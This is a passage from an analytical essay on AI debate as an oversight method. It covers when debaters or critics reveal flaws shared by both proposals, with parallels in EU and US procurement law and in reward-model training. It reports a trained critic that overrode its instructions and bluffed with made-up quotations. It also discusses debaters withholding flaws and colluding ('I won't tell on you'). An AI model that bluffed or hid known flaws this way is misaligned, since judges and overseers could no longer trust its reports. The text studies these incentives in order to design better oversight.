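Bob's chance of winning also depends on what else he can say. He can still bring up the rain, which would put Bali ahead, so he should do that before mentioning the exam. Alice is then likely to lose, which gives her a reason to bring up the exam herself. A side will therefore reveal the exam when it runs out of objections that hurt only its rival, provided it still has a turn left. This means Bob would do best to save the rain for the last statement of the debate. Kovařík and Carey note that a debater can get away with bolder claims when its rival has no chance to react, and that designers can randomise the order or have both sides speak at once. The rule that a debater who changes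 the subject concedes would also need an exception for objections to both plans.

The threat of disclosure gives Alice another reason to propose a trip after the exam, since a trip during exam week would probably get her a draw at best.

None of this follows if the traveller stays at home but still rewards whoever proposed the better trip. Kovařík and Carey's framework allows this because it separates the debaters' rewards from the answer the judge adopts. They suggest that a judge might be able to ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. If the rewards still follow the ranking of the trips, Bob gains nothing by naming the exam and loses *c*.

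### When both debaters expect to win

The likely loser speaks up only if it knows it is likely to lose. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested how well language models judge their own chances of winning. Ten models argued over six policy motions in 60 debates of three rounds each. After every speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory, with the first bet placed before it saw its rival's case.

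The average bet rose from 72.9 at the start to 83.3 at the end, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75. Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves, and tried several changes to the instructions. The last column of the table applies the rewards 1, −1 and 0 to the final bets.

| Setting | Average first bet | Average final bet | Gain from naming a shared flaw, as the debater would estimate it |
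|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | −0.58 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | −0.45 |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | −0.16 |
| Debaters told to consider why the rival could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | −0.37 |

A jury of AI judges gave the win to the side opposing the motion in about 70% of the debates between different models. The other side's chance was therefore about 0.3, and with that chance Bob would gain 0.27 by speaking. If he put his chance at 0.729, he would expect to lose 0.42 by speaking and would stay silent. The 70% figure is shaky because the judges often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with themselves when they judged the same debate twice, but the overconfidence doesn't depend on their verdicts.

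Telling the models that their odds were even corrected their first bets almost perfectly, but debaters who believe their odds are even don't reveal a shared flaw either. To do so, they would need to know how this particular debate was going. The judge might help by announcing provisional scores halfway through, although the leader would then know not to mention the flaw.

Overconfidence probably matters less for proposers trained on the actual rewards. If a losing model sometimes discloses a shared flaw and earns more when it does, training can strengthen that habit even if the model never estimates its chances correctly. Prasad and Nguyen's models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, had no such training. They are also well behind current models, which may judge their chances better.

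Increasing *R*, the reward for rejection, could overcome the overconfidence, but both debaters could then gain by submitting trips that nobody would take. A debater that puts its chance at 0.729 would speak if *R* were above 0.52. At that level, the two debaters would receive a total of more than 1 point when the traveller rejected both trips, and a total of 0 when the traveller chose one.

### Scoring rejection as a draw

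Kovařík warned about rewards of this kind in the post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. One of his examples is a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. Such a rule might make human discussions more productive, but he thinks it would very likely break debate as a safety method.

He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw in its rival's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but doing so is counterproductive if confusion means that both debaters lose.

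Kovařík doesn't give the starting odds, but the example works if they are even and the extra 5 percentage points apply only when the judge isn't confused. A debater who speaks then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge in the remaining 10%. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, staying silent scores 0 on average. Speaking scores 0.09 on average if confusion counts as a draw, and −0.01 if it counts as a loss for both debaters.

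In this example, only the rival's plan has the flaw, so the debater would have had every reason to name it in a forced choice. A badly designed right to reject could therefore be worse than none. If both debaters lose whenever the traveller stays at home, Bob may hold back a real objection to Alaska for fear that the traveller will lose interest in travelling altogether. Kovařík and Carey describe this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

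The objection applies to the rewards 1, 0 and 0, because rejecting both plans takes away the point that one debater would otherwise have won. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the debaters' total is zero whether the traveller picks Alaska, picks Bali or stays at home, so they have no joint reward to protect and the objection doesn't apply.

More generally, the total stays constant if *R* is halfway between *W* and *L*. A contest that pays 1 for winning and 0 for losing should pay each side ½ for rejection. Bob's gain from speaking then becomes

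*q*(*W* − *L*)(½ − *p*) − *c*.

This can be positive only if *p* is below ½. Scoring rejection as a draw answers Kovařík's objection, but evenly matched rivals still gain nothing by revealing a shared flaw.

A zero-sum rule would make them speak if the judge gave 1 point to whichever debater exposed the flaw that led to the rejection, and −1 to the other. Bob would then gain 2*q*(1 − *p*) − *c* by speaking, which is 0.75 if his chance of winning in silence is 0.5 and 0.43 if it is 0.7. This rule resembles the sample instruction of Irving and colleagues, under which the agent that said the most useful true thing wins. But it would give both debaters a reason to invent flaws, and the judge would have to decide who deserved the credit.

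Little evidence exists on how draws work in training. Kenton and colleagues report that their preliminary debates with draws did no better than training without a critic. Only one side submitted an answer in their game, so a draw did not mean rejecting two rival plans.

### Good plans that lose to staying at home

The formula for Bob's gain doesn't depend on whether the flaw is real. If his chance of winning is 0.3 and rejection counts as a draw, Bob gains from making a false accusation against both trips whenever it has more than a 12.5% chance of persuading the traveller. He might claim that an airline strike will ground all flights that week.

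Alice loses whatever Bob gains, so she will look for evidence that no strike is planned. This protects the traveller because she should find the strike easier to refute than the exam, in line with debate's original claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A penalty for exposed falsehoods would also help. Suppose the strike story has a 20% chance of making the traveller reject both trips, and Alice has a 60% chance of exposing it. Without a penalty, Bob gains 0.03 by telling it. If exposure transfers 0.1 points from him to Alice, he loses 0.03.

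Even a traveller who usually sees through invented objections may reject both trips too often. Suppose both trips clash with an exam in one debate out of ten, and a debater always objects to both, inventing an objection when there is no real one. The traveller rejects both trips after 80% of the real objections and 20% of the invented ones. In 100 debates, that makes 8 correct rejections and 18 mistaken ones.

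Each correct rejection saves the traveller 1 point, because Alaska in the exam week scores −1. Each mistaken rejection loses 7 points, the value of a good trip to Alaska. The right to reject therefore does far more harm than good in this example, losing 126 points to save 8. It would do more good than harm if the bad trips were at least 16 points worse than staying at home. A hospital that might lose its patients' allergy warnings could easily face comparably large losses.

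Irving and colleagues face a similar problem with questions that are too hard to answer. They want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Debate would be useless if that argument always won. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob could reply by naming an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

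They add that designers can measure only part of this balance. Designers can easily see when debaters plead ignorance so often that debate has become useless. They will find it harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its rival could not show this. Similarly, the hospital can count the plans it rejected, but may not learn which accepted plans it should have rejected until patients have come to harm.

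Rejecting both plans can also be harmful. If the supplier of the hospital's old database will stop repairing it next month, keeping it may be worse than losing the allergy warnings. The judge should compare the plans with what will happen if nobody acts, and should scrutinize that forecast as closely as the plans.

When rejection counts as a draw, the leading proposer has a reason to provide this scrutiny, because rejection would turn its probable win into a draw. Its rival has a reason to defend the status quo. When rejection counts as a loss for both, each proposer gains by making the status quo look bad and neither gains by defending it. The head of IT would then hear about the failing database but not about the notes box.

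### An advocate for staying at home

The hospital could instead appoint a third AI system as an advocate for the status quo. Suppose the advocate earns 1 when the judge rejects both plans and 0 otherwise, and the judge would reject them 10% of the time without hearing about the shared flaw. With *q* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.05, the advocate gains 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.67 by naming the flaw. This gain doesn't depend on how evenly the proposers are matched or on whether each expects to win. The advocate has no reason to help the judge choose between the two plans, so the hospital still needs the proposers to criticise each other.

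The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained is the closest working example, because its reward increased with how often the judge rejected the answer. It helped keep the judge accurate for longer, but it also shows the risks of rewarding rejection. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It ended up behaving the same way under a second set of instructions, which asked for the strongest case against the answer, so the reward had overridden the wording of the instructions.

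Some of the trained critic's objections were sound, such as that the solution had skipped steps. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff by making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. Kovařík had suggested such a reply in his post because a critic rewarded for finding flaws has too large an advantage when harmless features of an answer look like flaws.

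A critic whose reward doesn't depend on rejection may do less damage. Elasky and colleagues tested several critics, and where these helped the judge catch wrong answers, the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. But those critics weren't trained on the outcomes, so they had no opportunity to learn tricks that earn reward.

*MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics with a reward for being right where other models are wrong. Several models first answer a question, and the critic reads their answers before giving its own. The main part of its reward signal is

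2 × (the critic's accuracy − the other models' average accuracy).

If accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a critic that corrects an error shared by all the others scores 2. A critic that agrees with the others scores 0, whether they are right or wrong, and one that rejects a correct consensus scores −2. This scoring is close to the ideal reward for exposing shared flaws, but the trainer has to know the right answer. A hospital could approximate the reward by waiting to see whether a predicted defect appears, although it can't observe the defects of a plan it has rejected.

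| Arrangement | Who gains by exposing a real shared flaw | Who gains by inventing one |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection counts as a loss for both proposers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Rejection counts as a draw | The proposer that expects to lose | The proposer that expects to lose |
| An advocate earns reward for every rejection | The advocate | The advocate |
| A critic earns reward for a correct verdict | The critic | Nobody, if the trainer knows the right verdict |

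Adding an advocate to the same debate creates another difficulty, because two of the three parties can gain at the expense of the third even if the rewards always add up to the same total. Both proposers lose when the advocate wins, so each has a reason to back up the other's denial that the notes box matters.

The hospital can avoid this by holding two debates, each between two sides with opposite interests. In the first, the proposers compete and the head of IT picks the better plan. In the second, the winner defends that plan against the advocate. The loser has no further stake unless rejection leads to a new round of proposals, which would give it another chance to win. Both plans lose the allergy warnings, so this flaw doesn't help either proposer in the first debate, but it counts fully against the winning plan in the second. In the second debate, the winning proposer also has a strong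 incentive to point out that the old database is failing.

The second debate still depends on the advocate knowing about the notes box. An advocate with the same base model and instructions as the proposers may not know about it.

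## Public tenders in which every bid is defective

A losing proposer can gain from the rejection of every plan if a new round of proposals follows. Public procurement, or buying by public bodies, already gives some losers that chance. The buyer publishes its requirements, invites bids and ranks them, and a losing bidder can ask a court or review body to check the decision. A bid that breaches a mandatory requirement can't lawfully win, however well it ranks. A loser that proves the winning bid defective may therefore leave the buyer with no bid it can accept. The buyer may then cancel the competition and run a new one, in which the loser can bid again.

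### What a second contest is worth

Suppose two firms bid for a contract that would earn the winner a profit of €400,000. Both bids breach the same requirement, and the buyer has ranked firm B second. B thinks it still has a 10% chance of getting the contract, because firm A might withdraw. In a new contest, B's chance would be 45%.

| | Under the present ranking | In a new contest |
|---|---|---|
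| B's chance of the contract | 10% | 45% |
| B's expected profit | €40,000 | €180,000 |
| A's chance of the contract | 90% | 55% |
| A's expected profit | €360,000 | €220,000 |

If the buyer rejects both bids and starts again, B gains €140,000 on average and A loses the same amount. A complaint with a 30% chance of leading to a new contest is therefore worth €42,000 to B, which should complain if its legal and other costs are less than that. The new contest is like the draw in the holiday debate, because rejection leaves B better off than it is now.

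B gives up little by admitting that its own bid has the same defect, since that bid was probably going to lose anyway. Unlike the overconfident models that Prasad and Nguyen tested, B also knows its rank, because the buyer has announced it.

None of this helps B unless the law lets a firm with a defective bid complain about somebody else's.

### Four Italian disputes

EU law requires member states to offer a review to anyone who has or had an interest in obtaining a particular contract, if a breach of the rules has harmed or may harm them. Italian courts repeatedly asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this includes a bidder whose own bid was invalid. In such cases, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute.

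The first answer came in the CJEU's *Fastweb SpA contro Azienda Sanitaria Locale di Alessandria* (2013). According to *Fastweb and Challenges by Unsuccessful Tenderers* (2014), Fastweb had lost a local health authority's contract for voice and data telephony to Telecom Italia and its subsidiary Path-Net. Fastweb complained that the winning bid didn't meet the technical specifications, the winners replied that Fastweb's didn't either, and both complaints were correct.

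Under Italian law, the court had to examine the winners' reply first. If the reply was correct, Fastweb could not have won the contract and so had no standing to bring the case. A winner could therefore defend a defective bid by proving that its challenger's bid was defective too. The CJEU rejected this rule (Sanchez-Graells, 2013, *CJEU protects right to challenge public procurement decisions by non-compliant tenderers (C-100/12)*). It held that when two bidders challenge each other "on identical grounds", each has a legitimate interest in excluding the other, and the court may find that the buyer has no lawful bid to choose.

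Fastweb's dispute involved only two bids, but the CJEU's *Puligienica Facility Esco SpA (PFE) v Airgest SpA* (2016) involved more. Airgest, which runs Trapani Birgi airport in Sicily, wanted a contractor for three years of cleaning and ground maintenance, worth about €2 million. PFE came second and sued for the contract. GSA, the leader of the winning group, replied that PFE had not met the conditions for taking part. The regional court found for both of them. Although PFE and GSA had each challenged only the other, Airgest then excluded both firms and all the other bidders it had ranked, because their bids didn't conform to the specifications, and opened a new procedure.

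The CJEU said a bidder can benefit from a rival's exclusion either by receiving the contract directly or by winning a new procedure if the buyer excludes everyone and starts again. The court added that a defect in the two disputed bids might also affect the others, which could force the buyer to launch a new procedure. It held that neither the number of bidders nor any difference between their legal grounds mattered. After this ruling, the bids no longer needed to share the same flaw, since each could be invalid for its own reason.

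The third case concerned how likely a new contest had to be. In June 2015 the municipality of Auletta invited bids to design and carry out hydrogeological works in its historic centre, a contract worth about €6.9 million. The construction firm Lombardi came third. According to the CJEU's *Lombardi Srl v Comune di Auletta and Others* (2019), Lombardi argued that the winner, Delta Lavori, should have been excluded because its designer lacked the required characteristics. It also challenged the second-placed group. Delta Lavori replied that Lombardi itself had ceased to meet the eligibility criteria during the procedure. The regional court examined that reply first, accepted it and dismissed Lombardi's case.

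On appeal, Lombardi claimed an indirect interest because, even if its own bid was invalid, a ruling against the winner could lead the municipality to cancel the procedure and hold a new one. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, doubted that this was enough. It accepted that a court had to hear both sides when there were only two bidders, or when a successful complaint would force the buyer to repeat the whole procedure. Lombardi's complaint would not force a repeat, because other firms ranked below it and nobody had challenged their bids.

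Italian judges disagreed about such cases. Some heard the complaint regardless of how many firms had bid. Their critics objected that the complainant's interest was only speculative, because the buyer doesn't have to restart the competition. Other judges heard the complaint only if the remaining bids had the same defect, because otherwise the complainant would gain no real advantage. The Council of State wanted national courts to assess the complainant's interest case by case and to require the complainant to prove it.

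The CJEU disagreed. Lombardi didn't have to show that the lower-ranked bids were invalid, or that the municipality would have to start again. The municipality might find that it could select no other valid bid, or might cancel because the remaining valid bids didn't sufficiently meet its expectations, and "the mere existence of such a possibility" was enough. The ruling required the Italian courts to hear Lombardi's complaint but didn't decide whether the complaint was right.

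In Randstad Italia's case, the faults concerned the competition itself. A health agency in the Valle d'Aosta region excluded the firm from a contract for temporary staff because its technical score was below the minimum. Randstad challenged its exclusion and also argued that the scoring criteria were imprecise, that the agency hadn't justified the marks and that the evaluation committee was improperly appointed, according to the extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Randstad Italia SpA v Umana SpA and Others* (2021). Vague criteria or an improper committee could affect the assessment of every bid. The Council of State nevertheless refused to consider these complaints, holding that an excluded firm had no standing to make them.

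The CJEU's *EU law does not preclude the highest court in the judicial order* (2021), a press release on the ruling, explains that the refusal was wrong, because a new procedure was possible and no independent tribunal had yet upheld Randstad's exclusion when it sued. But EU law didn't oblige Italy to provide a further appeal. Randstad could seek compensation from the state, but eight years after Fastweb's case, the court of last resort could still refuse to hear a bidder that had the right to be heard.

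### Bidders whose exclusion is final

A bidder loses this right once its exclusion is final. An exclusion is final when the buyer has notified the bidder and an independent tribunal has found the exclusion lawful, or when the bidder can no longer challenge it. Counsel's *Bietergemeinschaft Technische Gebäudebetreuung GesmbH und Caverion Österreich GmbH v Universität für Bodenkultur* summarises the leading case. A Viennese university had received only two bids, and the CJEU held that Austria could refuse to hear the finally excluded bidder, even though that bidder claimed the winning bid should have been rejected too.

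Sanchez-Graells criticises this ruling in *ECJ creates randomness in right to challenge procurement decisions by excluded tenderers*. The Austrian courts had reasoned that irregularities in choosing another bid can't infringe the rights of a properly excluded bidder. That is sensible if the only purpose of a review is to protect the complainant. But if the buyer also relies on losing bidders to find defects, barring their challenges removes a source of information for reasons unrelated to whether their accusations are true. Two firms with equally invalid bids and the same evidence against the winner could receive different treatment because one court worked faster than another.

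In a 2023 dispute over a rescue service in Lombardy and Liguria, one company didn't bid because it failed a condition for taking part. It challenged the condition and lost. After the award, it told the buyer that Italy's competition authority had convicted all the bidders of rigging bids. The buyer kept its decision, and the CJEU held that Italian law could deny the company standing to challenge the award. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules on legal standing of operators challenging award decisions* describes the case, which Mondaq's *The ECJ on the review procedures of awards of public tenders* identifies as VZ v CA.

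In that case, the alleged misconduct affected every bid, and somebody outside the contest had noticed it and stood to gain by reporting it. The buyer could have reconsidered but chose not to. No bidder had an obvious reason to force the issue, because each had the same type of conviction it would have had to cite against the others. Loyens & Loeff think the company might have succeeded if it had submitted a bid despite failing the condition.

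### Who counts as an interested party in the United States

In the United States, a firm that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency that works for Congress. GAO hears protests only from an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest depends on the award. After an award, the protester must usually have a reasonable chance of being next in line if its protest succeeds. If other acceptable bidders rank ahead of it, GAO therefore usually dismisses the protest unless the protester shows that they should be ruled out too.

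GAO's *Modesto Management, LLC* (2025) is an example. The Department of Veterans Affairs sought elevator maintenance for its Minneapolis health care facility and intended to choose the cheapest acceptable offer. It received 17 quotations, found four acceptable, and chose Eleven Bravo's, at about $2.2 million. It rejected Modesto's because it considered the required technician résumés missing.

Modesto protested that Eleven Bravo was not an elevator company and would have to pass all the work to another firm, in breach of a limit on subcontracting. Even if that was true, three other acceptable firms with lower prices were ahead of Modesto. Modesto then suggested that many of those firms had the same problem, because few elevator companies had the certification that the contract required. This came close to alleging a shared flaw, but Modesto had no evidence about the individual firms. GAO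 called the allegations speculative and dismissed the protest.

A protester can fail even after challenging every firm ahead of it. PubKGroup's *Check Yourself* reports a case in which the protester was fifth in line and GAO found no merit in its challenge to at least one of the firms above it. In another case, summarised by LaChance, GAO rejected a protester's argument that a higher-rated firm had abandoned its claim by not protesting.

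In *Cashel Strategic, LLC* (July 2026), GAO applied the rule to allegations about a whole competition. The Air Force had chosen a partner for a 50-year lease of lodging at 23 installations. Cashel, a losing firm, alleged conflicts of interest involving an adviser to the Air Force. It had received unacceptable ratings, which it mostly didn't contest, and it didn't challenge the three acceptable firms between itself and the winner. GAO dismissed the case without deciding whether the conflicts existed.

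The position can be different when there are only two bidders. In GAO's *REEL COH Inc* (2020), the Army Corps of Engineers received two offers to replace a crane at a dam in Oregon. Knight Construction offered $21.3 million and REEL $26.6 million, against a government estimate of $17.7 million. The Corps found REEL's price unreasonably high, which made REEL ineligible. GAO agreed, but still let REEL argue that Knight lacked the necessary experience and that its schedule was unacceptable. If REEL was right on either point, neither firm could receive the contract, and GAO would usually recommend reopening the competition or inviting new offers. REEL could then try again at a lower price.

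GAO refused to hear REEL's other complaints, including one that Knight deserved a lower rating for past performance. A lower rating alone would have left Knight eligible and REEL too expensive. REEL could therefore gain only from objections that would leave the Corps with no acceptable offer, whereas Bob, in the holiday debate, gained by mentioning the rain and not the exam.

GAO then denied the protest on the merits. It found the Corps's evaluation reasonable and consistent with its published terms, which allowed Knight to count a major subcontractor's experience. Standing gave REEL a reason to look for a disqualifying defect, but GAO still had to decide whether there was one.

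The American rule is stricter than the European one. Under GAO's approach, Lombardi would probably have failed if its own bid was invalid, because an acceptable bidder ranked below it would have been next in line. The American rule filters out many complaints that would bring the complainant no contract, including some that would have warned of defects. The more bidders share a defect, the more of them a protester has to challenge, and the protester may have little access to their bids.

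### Delay and tactics

These cases took time, though the dates are not directly comparable because European courts and GAO work so differently.

| Case | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PFE | Call for bids to CJEU ruling | About 4 years and 2 months |
| Lombardi | Call for bids to CJEU ruling | About 4 years and 2 months |
| REEL COH | Protest to GAO's decision | 98 days |
| Modesto Management | Protest to GAO's decision | 75 days |

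The CJEU ruled on the airport contract almost four years after Airgest awarded it, although the contract was meant to run for only three. In both Italian cases, the CJEU answered only a preliminary question, and the national court still had to finish the case. The dates don't show how long the public went without the service, since a buyer may make other arrangements in the meantime. A firm that already supplies the service may profit from the delay even if its complaint fails.

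The possibility of a new contest also gives bidders a reason to withhold information. Suppose two firms are evenly matched, only one of them has noticed a defect in both bids, and a complaint about it always leads to a new contest. If that firm complains before the buyer ranks the bids, it has a 50% chance of winning the new contest. If it waits, it wins the first contest half the time and says nothing. When it loses, it complains and gets another 50% chance. Waiting raises its chance of winning to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, but half the time the buyer signs a contract without learning about the defect.

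Reporting deadlines can discourage bidders from withholding problems they have found. GAO dismissed one of Cashel's allegations partly because the firm had not reported the possible violation to the Air Force within 14 days of discovering it. However, it can be hard to prove when a firm first noticed a problem, and harder still with an AI system, whose knowledge may not appear in its output. A buyer could instead reward early reports of defects separately from the contract.

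The threat of tactical protests shouldn't be exaggerated. Perrone (2025), in *Modesto Management, LLC, B-423728*, notes that filings at GAO have fallen over roughly ten years. He points to expensive lawyers, strict deadlines, a low success rate and the risk of winning a protest but not the contract. The decline doesn't show how many of the remaining protests are tactical, and the same obstacles also deter firms with good complaints.

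### A second round from the same proposers

A hospital could copy the useful part of this system by announcing which plan had won and then inviting the losing AI proposer to argue that neither plan was acceptable. If the head of IT agreed, both proposers could compete again. This would motivate the loser only if its training rewarded it for winning the second round, so its reward could not be settled at the end of the first.

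The hospital would also need to look beyond its written requirements. They never mentioned the notes box, so both plans comply even though they lose the allergy warnings, and a bidder relying only on the requirements would have no breach to report. The losing proposer should therefore be free to argue that a plan that meets every requirement would still leave patients worse off than the old database does.

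Even then, a new contest may not produce a better plan. Firms that bid again can hire different experts and read the decision that rejected their bids. But if the hospital sends the same request to the same base model, the new proposers will probably repeat the mistake, because their knowledge and instructions have not changed. The beta-binomial model used earlier gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose 20% of plans have the flaw on average, and both plans in the first round had it.

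| Correlation between plans | Chance that both plans in the second round also have the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.91 | 94% |

The last row uses the correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between two answers from one model, though for estimates and not for plans.

If the loser has pointed out that both plans lose the allergy warnings, the hospital can add the warnings to its request, and the risk of losing them again should fall sharply. Flaws that nobody has named would remain as likely as before. If the hospital rejected the plans only because both seemed poor, it wouldn't know what to add. Before asking again, it would need a different model, new information from the nurses or an outside reviewer. Otherwise, it could wait weeks and receive two more plans that lose the warnings.

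## Ratings that let people reject every answer

Before the hospital asks for new plans, it needs to know what was wrong with the old ones. Suppose a rater notices that plans A and B both lose the allergy warnings, but the form only lets the rater choose the better plan. The rater ticks one, and nobody who reads the form later will learn about the flaw. The rater would have reported it if the form had allowed it, unlike the proposers, who gain nothing by revealing it.

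Forms like this affect more than one decision, because developers train AI systems on the completed forms. They often start with a reward model, which scores answers, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They then use its scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers.

### Scores that can all fall together

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *r1* and *r2*, the first wins with probability

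exp(*r1*) / (exp(*r1*) + exp(*r2*)),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Now lower both scores by the same amount *d*. The probability becomes

exp(*r1* − *d*) / (exp(*r1* − *d*) + exp(*r2* − *d*))
= exp(−*d*) exp(*r1*) / (exp(−*d*) (exp(*r1*) + exp(*r2*))),

and exp(−*d*) cancels, which leaves the original formula. With scores of 1 and 0.5, the first answer wins 62% of comparisons. If a shared flaw takes 3 points off each, the scores are −2 and −2.5, and the first answer still wins 62%.

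Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that these probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. They set the constant by requiring the scores to average zero, a convention unrelated to the answers' quality. In their results, the constant can even differ between prompts. A high score therefore means that an answer beats others to the same prompt, but all of them may be bad.

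A reward model can partly get around this by learning from other prompts. If its training data include pairs in which one plan drops safety information and the other keeps it, the model may learn to deduct points for dropping it. It would then score both of the hospital's plans lower, but the hospital still couldn't tell what score is too low to accept.

### A third choice with a fixed score

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting the rater reject both answers. They borrow from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among options, including the option of taking none. Rejection gets a fixed score of 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the probability that the rater rejects both answers is

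1 / (1 + exp(*r1*) + exp(*r2*)).

| Scores | Rater picks the first | Rater picks the second | Rater rejects both | First answer's share when the rater picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| −2 and −2.5 | 11% | 7% | 82% | 62% |

An ordinary comparison records only the last column. With the third choice, the shared flaw raises the rejection rate from about 19% to about 82%. Each answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often raters pick it to how often they reject both, so the data determine the scores completely. A score is positive when the answer is better than the rater's minimum standard and negative when it falls short.

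### Movie reviews and a stricter threshold

Rho and Lee tested the idea on best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to write positive movie reviews, then had it continue the openings of negative ones. To simulate a human rater who could choose one of two continuations or reject both, they used a sentiment classifier to score each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and gave rejection a score of 0. They then added random noise to all three scores and took the option with the highest total as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

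They then counted false acceptances, cases where the winning continuation was unacceptable but the reward model scored it above 0. These more than doubled, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. The total number of unacceptable winners may not have risen, since the average quality of the winners improved. With more candidates, it is more likely that one scores much higher than it deserves, and best-of-*N* sampling picks that one.

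Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the pass mark as the number of candidates grows. They studied scores on difficult prompts, for which the model almost never produced an acceptable answer. Suppose 98% of answers to such prompts score below 0. If the model writes 32 of them, at least one will score above 0 about 48% of the time. To bring that back to 2%, the pass mark must be one that a single answer exceeds only about 0.06% of the time. In the experiment, this method gave a pass mark of 0.599 for 16 candidates and 0.748 for 32.

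| Rule, with up to 32 candidates | Unacceptable winners approved | Acceptable winners rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Write all 32, pass mark 0 | 210 of 387 | 74 of 1,613 |
| Write 16 at a time and stop once one passes, pass mark 0 | 225 of 417 | 73 of 1,583 |
| Write 16 at a time and stop once one passes, raised pass mark | 63 of 399 | 548 of 1,601 |

Raising the pass mark cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also made the system reject a third of the acceptable winners, up from about 5%. The higher mark let through 147 fewer bad answers and 486 fewer good ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is likely for patient records but unlikely for movie reviews.

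At a pass mark of 0, the reward model still approved more than half of the bad winners. This may be partly because the noise was large compared with the scores. By the formula above, a simulated rater shown two reviews that were both as negative as the scale allows would still pick one of them 42% of the time.

The experiment, reported in a preprint, is a small demonstration on one task, and sentiment is much easier to judge than a plan for moving hospital records. The simulated choices followed the same formula as the reward model, so human raters' choices would probably fit it less well. Rho and Lee also trained only one reward model, so they didn't measure how much worse a model would do if trained without the reject-all option. The text describes 1,000 test prompts, but the reported outcomes add up to 2,000, which is slightly puzzling.

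### Rejections left out of the training data

Raters could already reject both answers in at least two large datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA, but the researchers did not use those rejections to train the reward model. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers. The raters could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid", which the instructions reserved for answers so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. They could not call two answers equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The researchers excluded the "neither" ratings before training.

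The larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), goes further by removing every sample that even one rater had marked "neither", leaving 40,476 samples. Raters had to explain each choice in a sentence or two, so removing a sample also discards the explanation of what was wrong with both answers.

Removing every pair that any rater marked "neither" is reasonable for training a Bradley–Terry model, which can't use such ratings, but it unfortunately keeps the pairs whose shared flaw nobody noticed. Suppose five raters each have an independent 20% chance of noticing the lost allergy warnings, and would mark "neither" if they did. At least one rater notices in 67% of such pairs, and the filter removes those. Nobody notices in the other 33%, which enter the training data as ordinary comparisons.

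HelpSteer2 records absolute quality separately from its comparisons. Before comparing two answers, raters scored each one on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, so a rater who noticed a shared flaw could mark both answers down. Wang and colleagues trained some reward models to predict the helpfulness scores and others on the comparisons. They trained their best model on the helpfulness scores and then on the comparisons. The second stage can shift all of the model's scores up or down from the original scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores.

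The standard test would not reveal such a drift. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench, which gives a reward model a better and a worse answer to each of 2,985 prompts and checks whether the model scores the better one higher. Adding 3 points to every score would not change the result.

### "Both are bad" on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects rejections on a much larger scale. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties.

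Arena has ranked AI models with the Bradley–Terry model since its early days, according to its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The basic version of Bradley–Terry doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Users in an undated Hugging Face discussion, *Human level representation?*, say that a "both are bad" vote had the same effect as a tie.

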